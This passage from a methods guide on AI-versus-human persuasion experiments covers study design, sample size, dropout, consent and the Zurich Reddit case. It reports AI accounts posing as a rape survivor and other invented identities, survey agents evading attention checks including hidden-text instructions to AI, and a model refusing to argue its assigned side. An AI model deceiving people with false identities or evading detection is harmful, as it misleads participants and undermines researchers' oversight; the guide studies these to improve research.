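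Recording people's guesses about their partner is useful with any of these choices, but comparing people who guessed differently can't replace assigning labels at random. In a debate experiment described in PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, about 75% of people recognised GPT-4 as an AI, and those who thought their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their minds. The belief may have made them more open to persuasion, or they may have decided that only an AI could argue so well.

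### Asking about suspicion without creating it

Asking "Did you suspect that your partner was an AI?" tells people that it might have been one, which invites hindsight bias. The problem is worse when people have already been told the answer. In their scam experiment, Gressel and colleagues asked participants to respond to the statement "I was convinced that [LLM Partner Name] was a human" only after revealing that this partner was the AI.

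It is safer to start with broad questions after the last measure of belief or behaviour, and to stop participants from going back to change their answers:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. How would you describe your partner?
3. Did anything about the conversation seem unusual?
4. Do you think your partner was a person or an AI, and how sure are you from 0 to 100?
5. If you thought it was an AI, when did this first occur to you?

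The first three questions can reveal suspicion that nobody prompted. The fourth is needed because many people write too little for their answers to be classified. When Boissin and colleagues put an open question to participants who had been told they were talking to an expert, 45% wrote as if their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% didn't write enough to tell. Every group should get the same questions, and the people who classify the answers shouldn't know which group each answer came from.

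Researchers should not simply remove people who saw through a false label. These people may be more sceptical than average, and a strong or weak argument may itself have made them suspicious. The main analysis should include everyone under the label they received, as random assignment requires. Researchers can then estimate the effect of believing the label from the difference between the two randomly assigned groups:

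effect of believing the partner is a person = difference in persuasion between labels ÷ difference in the share who believe the partner is a person

In a hypothetical example, 80% of people told their partner is a person believe it, while 10% of those told their partner is an AI think it is really a person. The human label raises persuasion by 3.5 points. Dividing this by 0.7, the difference between the two proportions, gives an effect of 5 points among people whose belief depended on the label. This calculation assumes that the label affects persuasion only by changing what people believe about their partner, and that it never makes anyone believe the opposite of what it says. The estimate is also very imprecise if few people believe the label.

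### Choosing the human baseline

The right human baseline is the people the AI would replace or compete with. A charity deciding whether to replace volunteers with a chatbot needs to compare the two. Testing a claim that AI has surpassed human ability requires experts with time to prepare and a good reason to win. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over ordinary crowd-workers was twice its lead over coached debaters, so a claim that AI is better than humans means little unless it specifies which humans.

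Borrowing a baseline from an earlier experiment is as risky for persuasion as for lie detection. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review of seven studies that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between studies. Most of the variation came from the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

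AI and human persuaders also need the same information. If the AI receives a participant's first rating and reasons, human persuaders should see them too. Background knowledge is harder to equalise, since a model has learned about most topics in training. Researchers can give human persuaders briefing notes or time for research, and should report how much of each they provided. Human persuaders should be allowed to search the web during the conversation only if they could do so in the situation the experiment represents.

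As in hidden-role games, people compared with an AI need a bonus for achieving its goal and the same permission to lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that human persuaders were no more successful when they argued for their own initial answer than when they argued against it. This is evidence against a concern some researchers have, that people argue badly for positions they reject. The finding may not apply to moral or political topics, where people have stronger commitments.

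Partners build up a track record over repeated conversations, and this can affect how persuasive they are later. In the same study, being helpful earlier made AI advisers more persuasive but not human advisers. If the AI gives good advice in the early rounds and the human advisers don't, the later rounds no longer compare persuasive skill alone. Researchers can avoid this by assigning right and wrong answers to AI and human advisers in the same order, or by using each participant only once.

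### When to match speed and length

Most AI systems write faster and at greater length than people do. Whether a study should remove this advantage depends on what it is meant to find out. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and human staff should test the chatbot at full speed, because that is how the campaign would use it. If cost also matters, the campaign should compare persuasion per pound spent as well as per conversation.

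Matching an AI's writing speed and length to a person's makes sense if the question is whether the AI chooses better arguments. An AI with limited speed only tied with coached debaters, which suggests that much of AI's usual lead depends on speed and length. The lead is still real and fair, since chatbots in ordinary use have no such limit.

Researchers can also match human and AI persuaders by helping the humans, who could prepare long passages in advance or work in groups on each reply. If the AI's lead disappears when people can send as much information as it does, the amount of information probably explains the lead.

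A delay can also keep participants from recognising the AI. A delay used for this purpose should vary with message length, as typing time does, and researchers should check participants' guesses to see whether it worked. They should also report the delay as a change to the AI, because it may make the AI less persuasive as well as harder to recognise.

### The model's version, instructions and refusals

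Researchers should report the AI partner's exact version, the dates of the conversations, the full instructions and any tools the model could use. "ChatGPT" is not precise enough, because companies update models without changing their names. The two versions of GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, were not equally persuasive. If possible, researchers should use a fixed version. If the company withdraws it during the experiment, they should analyse the conversations before and after the change separately.

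Instructions can favour one side of the comparison. If researchers try 20 sets of instructions and keep the most persuasive, the AI has had a form of training that human persuaders lack unless they also get practice and feedback. Giving several models identical instructions can also be unfair, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. One solution is to refine each model's instructions using the same number of trial conversations, then test the final versions on new participants.

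A model may refuse to argue for its assigned side, as GPT-5.2 usually did in Costello and colleagues' experiments. If the model is posing as a person, a refusal can reveal that it is an AI, for example by mentioning its guidelines. Human persuaders can refuse less noticeably by making a half-hearted case, so researchers should decide in advance what counts as a real attempt, apply that standard to both human and AI transcripts, and report how often each group failed to meet it.

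## Recruiting people, setting the sample size and keeping sessions running

A live experiment needs everyone online at the same time, unlike a questionnaire, which people can fill in whenever they like. If one person leaves, the others may have nobody to talk to. This makes live studies expensive, and it can also bias their results, because an AI partner is always available and never leaves.

### Where the people come from

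Many researchers recruit through online panels, companies that keep a pool of people willing to take part in studies for pay. Moore and colleagues used one called Prolific, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. Panels are convenient and can supply a sample that resembles a country's population. But their members have chosen to do online studies, and people who would never sign up to talk with a stranger may respond differently.

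Volunteers, like the festival visitors who played RogueAI, cost less but have little reason to stay once they get bored. Most public So Long Sucker sessions never reached the end. Students can come to one room at a fixed time, which largely solves the problem of matching players, but they tend to be young and similarly educated.

Experts are the hardest people to find and the most expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary crowd-workers £12 an hour to act as persuaders, debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the persuader's time cost £2.80, £7 or about £33 per conversation, before any prizes, preparation or gaps between partners. Experts also need time to learn the software, or researchers may mistake trouble using a chat window for weak persuasion. The debaters each had about five practice conversations with real participants before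 the first experiment. The human persuaders didn't seem to tire after many conversations in a row, since their results did not decline over time.

### Matching people who arrive at different times

Participants usually wait in an online waiting room until the software finds them a partner. The wait is shorter if everyone arrives at about the same time, so Hackenburg's team opened its experiments for only four hours a day and had the human persuaders logged in throughout.

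Waiting for a partner can make the groups differ before the conversations start. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), software randomly placed each new arrival in a queue for either a human partner or an AI. An AI is available immediately, but people in the human queue have to wait for someone else to arrive. If impatient people give up, those who get human partners will be more patient on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a partner, because one had to be free, but this did not change the AI's advantage in persuasion.

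One remedy is to make people wait about as long for an AI as for a person. Another is to assign partners only when a human partner is free, so that everyone who enters the experiment could have been assigned either a human or an AI. This leaves some human partners idle, which is costly if they earn £140 an hour.

Participants need pay for the time they spend waiting. Prolific requires at least £6 an hour, recommends £9, and calculates the rate from the median time people take. A £3 payment for a 15-minute session is £12 an hour. With a 10-minute wait, the rate falls to £7.20, and with a 20-minute wait it falls to £5.14, which is below the minimum. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* tells researchers not to use bonuses to reach the minimum.

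Free software now handles much of this work. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that lets researchers set up live experiments without programming. Participants can read the instructions and pass a comprehension check in a lobby, then move into groups with others who are online. The software removes people it can't match in time and shows the experimenter who has become inactive. In its first year of public access, 88 researchers used it with 9,195 participants. Qian and colleagues say that older tools such as Empirica, oTree and zTree also support multiplayer games, but need substantial programming skill and were not designed for language models as players.

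In Pairit, the platform behind *Collaborating with AI Agents*, researchers describe the whole procedure in a single configuration file, including the random assignment, matching, timers and AI agents, which makes it easier for another team to check or repeat the study (Ju and Aral, *Pairit*, 2026). Games with fast movement need more specialised software than typed conversation does, because even a moderate network delay can make a game at 30 to 60 frames per second unplayable. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) presents a system that avoids this problem by running the game on each player's own computer.

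### When one player leaves

Games with more people are more likely to end early because someone leaves. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving early, a conversation between one person and an AI has a 95% chance of reaching the end, a conversation between two people 90%, and a game among six people only 74%. All-human groups will therefore leave more games unfinished than groups of the same size that include AIs, even if people enjoy every kind of partner equally.

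If a participant drops out before a game starts, the simplest solution is to bring in someone else. Deliberate Lab lets experimenters replace a participant mid-session, but in a game like Avalon the newcomer would have missed the earlier accusations and votes. Replacing the missing player with an AI changes what the experiment tests. It is usually better to end the game, pay the people who stayed, and record who left and when. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the software ended any conversation in which either side was inactive for four minutes.

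Researchers should decide before the study how to score abandoned games. If people quit when an AI is about to beat them, dropping those games makes the AI look weaker than it is. Counting them as losses for the person who quit avoids this, but it gives a loss to people whose internet connection failed. Reporting the results both ways shows whether the choice matters.

Researchers can use Lee bounds to check whether unequal dropout could explain a result. Suppose 97% of people with an AI partner give a final rating, compared with 95% of people with a human partner. Researchers can remove the most persuaded 2% from the AI group, so that both groups keep the same share, and then compare them. If the AI still leads in this worst case, unequal dropout probably doesn't explain its lead. The method assumes that anyone who stayed with a human partner would also have stayed with an AI. Hackenburg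 and colleagues used it to check the effect of the low dropout in their experiments.

### How a persuasion study lost most of its games

Moore and colleagues' experiments with human targets had much heavier losses. In the second of the three experiments, which used role-play, participants started 413 games and left 47 unfinished. In another 182, the target failed a check before the conversation, in which they had to choose the proposal that best fitted their assigned values and the facts they had. That left 184 games (45%). In the third experiment, targets had their own values. Participants started 422 games and left 52 unfinished, and the target failed the check in another 224. That left 146 games (35%).

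| Targets' values | Persuader | Condition | Finished games | Failed the check | Games kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Person | Hidden | 98 | 55% | 44 |
| Assigned | Person | Revealed | 101 | 39% | 62 |
| Assigned | o3 | Hidden | 87 | 51% | 43 |
| Assigned | o3 | Revealed | 80 | 56% | 35 |
| Their own | Person | Hidden | 104 | 45% | 57 |
| Their own | Person | Revealed | 100 | 52% | 48 |
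| Their own | o3 | Hidden | 83 | 72% | 23 |
| Their own | o3 | Revealed | 83 | 78% | 18 |

Excluding data can bias the comparison if the partner could have caused the exclusion. Unfinished games carry this risk because a target may leave if the persuader is slow or pushy. A human persuader can also disconnect, which o3 can't do in the same way. The published breakdown covers only finished games, so readers can't tell from it whether one kind of persuader had more unfinished games.

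A check before the conversation is much safer, because the persuader can't have affected the target's answers yet. Excluding people who fail it mainly reduces precision, but it also narrows the sample. The role-play results cover only people who understood their assigned values well enough to apply them. The results with people's own values cover only those whose first choice matched their survey answers, and they may have clearer or more stable opinions than most.

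But in the third experiment, targets failed the check in 75% of games with o3 and 49% of games with human persuaders. Random assignment should have produced similar rates, and the gap is hard to attribute to chance, even though the same people played several games each.

One possible cause is that targets could play up to five games, always with the same kind of persuader. From the second game on, they had already talked to o3 or a person before taking the check, and those conversations may have made them more or less careful. People whose survey answers didn't fit any available game may also have ended up mostly in one group, since the experiment had only 79 participants in three roles. Analysing only each target's first game would rule out the effect of earlier conversations, but would leave very little data.

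Moore and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the games excluded for failed checks put back in. In both experiments, o3 still had a significant lead over people when it could see the target's values and knowledge. Its lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment went from non-significant (p = 0.58) to significant (p = 0.007, or 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The difference between o3's hidden and revealed results was no longer significant.

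The larger sample isn't necessarily better, because some of the restored targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start, and their games would count as successes even if the persuader had no effect. The safest conclusion is that o3 beat people when it had the target's details. Whether it beat them without those details depends on which games the analysis includes.

The team planned 200 games per condition but halved this target during the second experiment because replacing the lost games would have cost too much. The researchers decided this before looking at the experiment's data, so they couldn't have chosen a stopping point to get the results they wanted. No condition reached the new target of 100 games.

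### How many games are enough

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of games needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the hidden role-play games, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and people 34%. Detecting a true difference of that size would take

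n = 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.2244) ÷ 0.17² ≈ 129 games per condition.

With groups of 43 and 44, the experiment had about 37% power to detect a true 17-point lead for o3, so it would have missed such a lead almost two times out of three. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that o3 and people were equally persuasive.

The sample size is better based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice than on the difference observed in a small earlier study, which could easily be too large or too small. Detecting a difference between 44% and 34% takes about 370 games per condition, nearly three times as many as detecting one between 51% and 34%.

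Some researchers set the sample size by the resources they have. Hackenburg and colleagues did no power calculation but preregistered a plan to recruit as many people as the panel, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. This is reasonable for a sample that large, but researchers with a small budget would do well to calculate first whether the sample they can afford is large enough to answer their question.

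### When several results come from one person

The formula assumes that every game is independent. Five games with the same target are not, because someone who is easy to persuade in one game will probably be easy to persuade in the next. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of games per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If each target plays five games and *r* is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the requirement rises from 129 games per condition to about 232. The 0.2 is an assumption, which a pilot study could replace with an estimate.

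| Games per target | Multiplier | Games per condition | Targets per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 129 | 129 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 155 | 78 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 232 | 47 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 361 | 37 |

Having each person play more games reduces the number of people needed at first, but the benefit soon shrinks. With this correlation, each condition needs at least 26 targets however many games they play. This calculation assumes that each target stays in one condition. If everyone plays in both, researchers can compare each person with themselves and may need fewer people.

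The same problem arises with persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiment, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, about 51 each. If results from the same canvasser were correlated at just 0.02, the multiplier would be 2, and the 975 conversations would carry about as much information as 490 independent ones.

A group game is an extreme case. The four good players in a six-player game of Avalon always win or lose together, so the correlation between their results is 1, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, and their four results count as one observation. Thirty games among 180 different people therefore provide 30 observations of which side won. If the same groups play more than once, thirty games provide somewhat fewer.

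When each participant plays several games, researchers usually analyse the results with a mixed-effects model. Suppose Amira refuses the persuader's proposal in all five of her games and Ben accepts it in all five of his. A simple analysis counts these as ten independent results. A mixed-effects model estimates how easy each person is to persuade in general, along with the average difference between conditions, so it doesn't count Ben's five acceptances as five independent successes for his persuader.

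A mixed model includes both fixed and random effects. Fixed effects are the differences the researchers want to measure or adjust for, such as whether the persuader is an AI. Random effects describe variation among the people or topics in the study, which the model treats as a sample from a larger population. Moore and colleagues included random effects for participants and for the five scenarios. Hackenburg's team included them for both persuaders and targets, because each persuader talked to many targets and many targets returned for more conversations.

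These models can't compensate for having too few people. In one of Hackenburg's analyses, the model estimated zero variation in skill among the 56 debaters, which is implausible, so the researchers used the average variation across all the human groups instead.

### Participants who get help from AI

If human persuaders paste in replies from a chatbot, the human baseline partly measures AI persuasion. If targets paste them in, the experiment measures how well one AI persuades another.

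This kind of help seems to be common. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked machine-written, and one included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", though some participants may have had innocent reasons for copying or pasting.

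Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This blocks the easiest way to bring in outside text, although a determined person can retype an answer from a phone. Disabling pasting may also slow down honest persuaders who would normally paste in prepared text, so researchers who do this should report it as a restriction on the human persuaders.

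Asking people not to use AI can reduce its use, but Rilla and colleagues point out that drawing attention to AI can also make participants suspect that their partner is one. This is especially a problem when the experiment conceals who the partner is. Every group should get the same warning, preferably at sign-up and well before the conversation.

### Automated respondents

Westwood also showed that an AI agent can complete a whole survey without help. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, had an invented identity and a memory of its earlier answers. It simulated mouse movements and made occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

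This doesn't show that such agents are common in panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link from one that joins a panel, builds a credible account and finds studies by itself. Westwood demonstrated only the first kind. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

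A more recent study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers couldn't test.

The best evidence on AI agents answering online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 checks on AI agents, on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on participants from seven online sources. The five most effective checks flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6.0% of participants from Prolific, 19.6% from Qualtrics and 41.0% from Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. People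 who look up or paste an answer can also fail the checks, so these figures are not the share of AI agents.

Five checks still worked well:

- Typing records caught the most agents, by flagging text that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes.
- A multi-part question that is easy for AI and very hard for people exposed agents that answered it correctly.
- Two checks used transparent text, which people can't see, to tell an AI to give an unlikely answer. One asked it to choose an option and the other to write something.
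- Google's reCAPTCHA tool looked for automated behaviour on the page.

The other seven checks, including an ordinary attention check and a question about AI use, either caught few agents or wrongly flagged many people.

Together, the five effective checks caught every commercial agent that worked alone, but missed a third of the surveys that ChatGPT Atlas completed with some human help. An agent built with full knowledge of the checks was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it to earn money would have meant a loss. That loss will shrink as models get cheaper, and it doesn't deter someone who wants to distort the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their checks so that nobody can design an agent to evade them.

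The checks were tested in surveys, so their detection rates may not apply to live chat. Keystroke records should still be useful there, but the checks may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, which is probably the greater risk in a persuasion study. Experiments that measure reaction times may also be vulnerable to bots. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) report that several of their 39 Prolific participants had response times like those of a simulated bot. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that those participants were bots.

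Careless or dishonest people may still be a bigger problem than AI agents. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. The article also describes how Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that they were people, often with poor English, who completed surveys for money. An experiment with live conversation therefore needs a short typing or language task as well as checks for AI.

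All of these should come before random assignment, as should checks for inattention. If researchers discover AI use during the conversation, they should report the results with and without the participants who used it.

### Keeping records and catching changes in the model

The software should record when each person arrived, which group they joined, how long they waited, every message they sent and why they left. Researchers can then count how many people left at each stage and see whether the numbers differ between groups. Deliberate Lab, for example, exports the experiment's settings, chat transcripts and survey answers.

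The log should also show the delay and any error for each AI reply. The service can fail even with a fixed model version, such as the dated o3 that Moore and colleagues used. If a model takes a minute to answer, participants may leave or guess that something is wrong. Sending the model the same few test messages every morning can reveal changes in how fast it replies, how long its replies are or how readily it argues. Running all the conditions at the same time keeps such a fault from affecting only one of them.

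Deliberate Lab lets researchers edit an AI's instructions while a session is running. This is helpful in a pilot, but in the main study an edit means participants before and after it had different partners. If a serious fault makes an edit unavoidable, researchers should record when they made it and treat it like a change of model version.

### What a study costs

Suppose a university team repeats the hidden role-play comparison between o3 and human persuaders, with 232 usable games for each, and pays $15 an hour, as Moore and colleagues did. If each game takes 15 minutes including the wait, and bonuses average 50 cents, each participant earns $4.25 per game. Prolific charges universities and non-profits a fee of one third on both basic pay and bonuses, which raises the cost to $5.67 per participant. Games with o3 need one paid participant, and games with a human persuader need two.

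| Assumption about losses | Games started per condition | Payments to participants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 232 | 696 | $3,944 |
| 11% of games unfinished, targets checked before matching | 262 | 786 | $4,454 |
| 55% of games lost, as in the role-play experiment | 521 | 1,563 | $8,857 |

A company would pay about $9,490 in the last case because its fee is 42.857%. These totals leave out staff time, tax on the fee and the cost of running the model. They may slightly overstate the cost of unfinished games, since Prolific doesn't charge for people who withdraw or run out of time.

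Targets could take the check in the waiting room, before the software pairs them with a persuader. The team would owe a small payment to those who failed, but would no longer pay two people for a conversation it would discard. In this example, this would save up to $4,400, about half the budget.

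## Consent, deception of participants and protection from harm

People can consent to a study only if they know what it involves, but in experiments on deception that knowledge can bias the result. Someone who knows that a chatbot will push a bad investment will be on guard against it, so researchers have a reason to conceal the information that participants would most want.

Researchers often need to conceal less than they think. They can truthfully state on the consent form that a partner may be a person or an AI and may try to change the participant's mind. Participants then don't know which condition they are in, but they haven't been lied to. If the experiment does need a lie, researchers can use authorised deception, in which they state on the form that they will withhold or misstate some details until the end, and let people decide whether to take part. Either form will make participants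 more suspicious, but it affects every group equally, so comparisons between groups remain fair.

### When research rules allow concealment

The US Common Rule governs research on people that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. It lets an ethics board waive or alter consent under five conditions:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the kind of risk people meet in daily life or routine examinations.
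- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses information that identifies people, researchers could not practicably do it without that information.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants learn the relevant facts afterwards, where appropriate.

Brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to take part can be exempt from most of these regulations. The exemption covers deception only if participants agreed in advance to be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purpose.

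The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The British Psychological Society also considers deception inappropriate if participants are likely to be angry or upset when they find out.

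In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists four checks that ethics boards apply to a study without consent: the risk is low, no other method would work, the knowledge gained justifies waiving consent, and participants are promptly debriefed and can remove their data. A study inside a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

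Gressel's team passed a similar check for its week-long scam experiment. The ethics board accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that disclosure would have invalidated the study, and that no honest alternative was feasible. The team also had to debrief participants immediately from a script and offer to delete their data. The judgement about risk is debatable because few people's everyday messaging includes a week of daily conversation with a partner whose job is to win their trust.

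### Why economists rarely lie to participants

Experimental economists largely refuse to deceive participants, and some of the field's journals won't publish studies that do. Their main reason is that an economics experiment depends on participants believing that their choices will earn them the promised money. If participants learn that researchers lie, they may stop believing the instructions in later experiments, including those run by other teams. Most economists do accept leaving information out.

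Researchers can test how expecting an AI partner changes the outcome without using a false "human" or "AI" label, which this norm seems to rule out. They could truthfully tell 500 people that they have a 90% chance of getting an AI partner, and another 500 that they have a 10% chance. About 450 people in the first group and 50 in the second will then talk to the AI. Because these two sets of people have the same partner, comparing them shows the effect of the expectation.

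Telling participants the truth requires a larger experiment because the groups are so unequal. Adding the matching comparison among people with human partners reduces the number needed, but the experiment still needs about 2.8 times as many participants as one with false labels and four equal groups. It needs even more if being told of a 90% chance affects people less than a flat statement does.

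### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. The forum has almost 4 million members, who award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

The team described its method in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies, picked one through a knockout tournament judged by a model, and waited at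 least ten minutes before posting it.

| Source of reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the researchers had discarded 583 of 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. If none of those posts produced a delta, and each condition lost a similar share of posts, the AI's rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, still above the human rate but much closer to it. The human rate also covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put in little effort.

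Profiling the posters was one of the most invasive parts of the experiment, and it had no detectable benefit. The personalised AI was about 1 percentage point ahead of the generic one, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

### The false identities

The moderators gave examples of the AI's replies in their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, it claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15 and described the woman responsible.

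Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. They found that 43% claimed a social, professional or experiential identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. They also classified 46% as targeting someone's identity, but that category includes even passing mentions of teenagers or American tourists.

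The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. A comment in the voice of an invented rape survivor passed that review, so either they did not regard false testimony as harmful or they reviewed the comments carelessly.

### What the ethics committee had approved

The university received the application in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, it covered four studies on using AI to reduce polarisation in political discussion, one of which involved AI agents in online forums. The ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*,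 a university spokesperson said this advice was not legally binding.

The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and told participants nothing. They also switched from the values-based arguments described in their application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent and that ethics and privacy were not a concern.

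It was hard to establish who was responsible for the experiment. *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, published by Swissinfo, reports the university's position that the experiment was not its project because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started it only afterwards. Yet the faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. An approval should therefore state who is responsible for the study if a researcher takes another job, and which changes need a new review.

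### The reaction and the arguments

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and informed the members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first defended their work, then apologised and decided not to publish it.

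In a defence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that members had asked for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They added in their summary that paid participants know they are being observed and may not behave as they would in real life. The university initially judged the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress.

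Critics rejected the claim of low risk. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Others said it had damaged the forum, which depends on members believing they are debating people. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

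The researchers were right that downloaded posts can't show how people respond to an AI in a live debate. But the need for secrecy explains only why they didn't warn each poster, not why they bypassed the moderators, who could have kept the secret. Even if the researchers expected the moderators to refuse, that didn't justify not asking them. A realistic test also didn't require inventing trauma or profiling people's ethnicity. The researchers could have recruited members who agreed to receive some AI replies over the following months, without knowing which ones. That would have been less natural, but still far more realistic than a paid survey.

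Hurst says an ethics committee should have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but admits the committee might not have foreseen the false identities. Committees reviewing AI experiments therefore need sample conversations as well as a description of the method.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but argue for field experiments done openly. Researchers also continue to run less intrusive studies without consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts, some posing as human, gave awards to Reddit users. An unexpected award is much less likely to hurt anyone than a false story of abuse, but the planned debriefing, a public post after publication, will miss many of the people affected.

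### How the Personal Imitation Game hid its AI

The Personal Imitation Game, in which players try to tell a friend from an impersonator, had an exemption for the version with human players only. The version with an AI had a separate protocol that let the researchers conceal the AI until the debriefing.

| | Zurich experiment | Personal Imitation Game |
|---|---|---|
| Did people agree to be in a study? | No | Yes |
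| Did they expect someone to deceive them? | No | Yes, as part of the game |
| What did the researchers conceal? | The study, the AI and its false identities | The AI, and who was playing whom in the last round |
| Who could intervene? | A researcher who read comments before posting | A facilitator who watched every game live |
| When did people learn the truth? | Weeks or months later, from the moderators | At the end of the session |

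The facilitator could stop a game if players began to discuss information that could identify someone, or if the AI revealed something about a third party, such as a friend's name. This never happened in the ten sessions, but the true risk could still have been as high as 26% per session, because a risk that high would produce no incidents in ten sessions about one time in 20.

The payments were fair too. In the version without an AI, players earned money only by winning, and three of the 30 earned nothing. In the rounds with a hidden AI, everyone received $10 whatever the result, so nobody lost money because of a deception they hadn't agreed to.

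The design still had weak points. All 20 participants were friends or colleagues of the lead researcher, whom the AI was imitating, and it is harder to refuse a friend than a stranger. The AI also drew on his messages with 2,949 other people who had never agreed to their use. *Who are you?* reports that, to limit the risk to these people, only the lead researcher saw the original messages, he removed names and sensitive conversations, and the team destroyed the processed archive at the end.

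### The main kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is giving participants false beliefs, which is more serious on some subjects than others. Someone who leaves an experiment with the wrong idea about a medicine, for example, may act on it the same day. Researchers can reduce this risk by using invented products or questions with little bearing on daily life, although participants may then care less about the answer.

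Lost money is the easiest harm to prevent. Participants should risk only a bonus, never their basic pay or savings, and researchers can return any losses at the end. In a scam experiment, researchers can replace the request for money with a harmless one, as Gressel's team did. Some harms continue after the session. If a persuasive AI leads participants to sign a real petition, an organisation will have their names and email addresses, so the debriefing should explain how to withdraw both.

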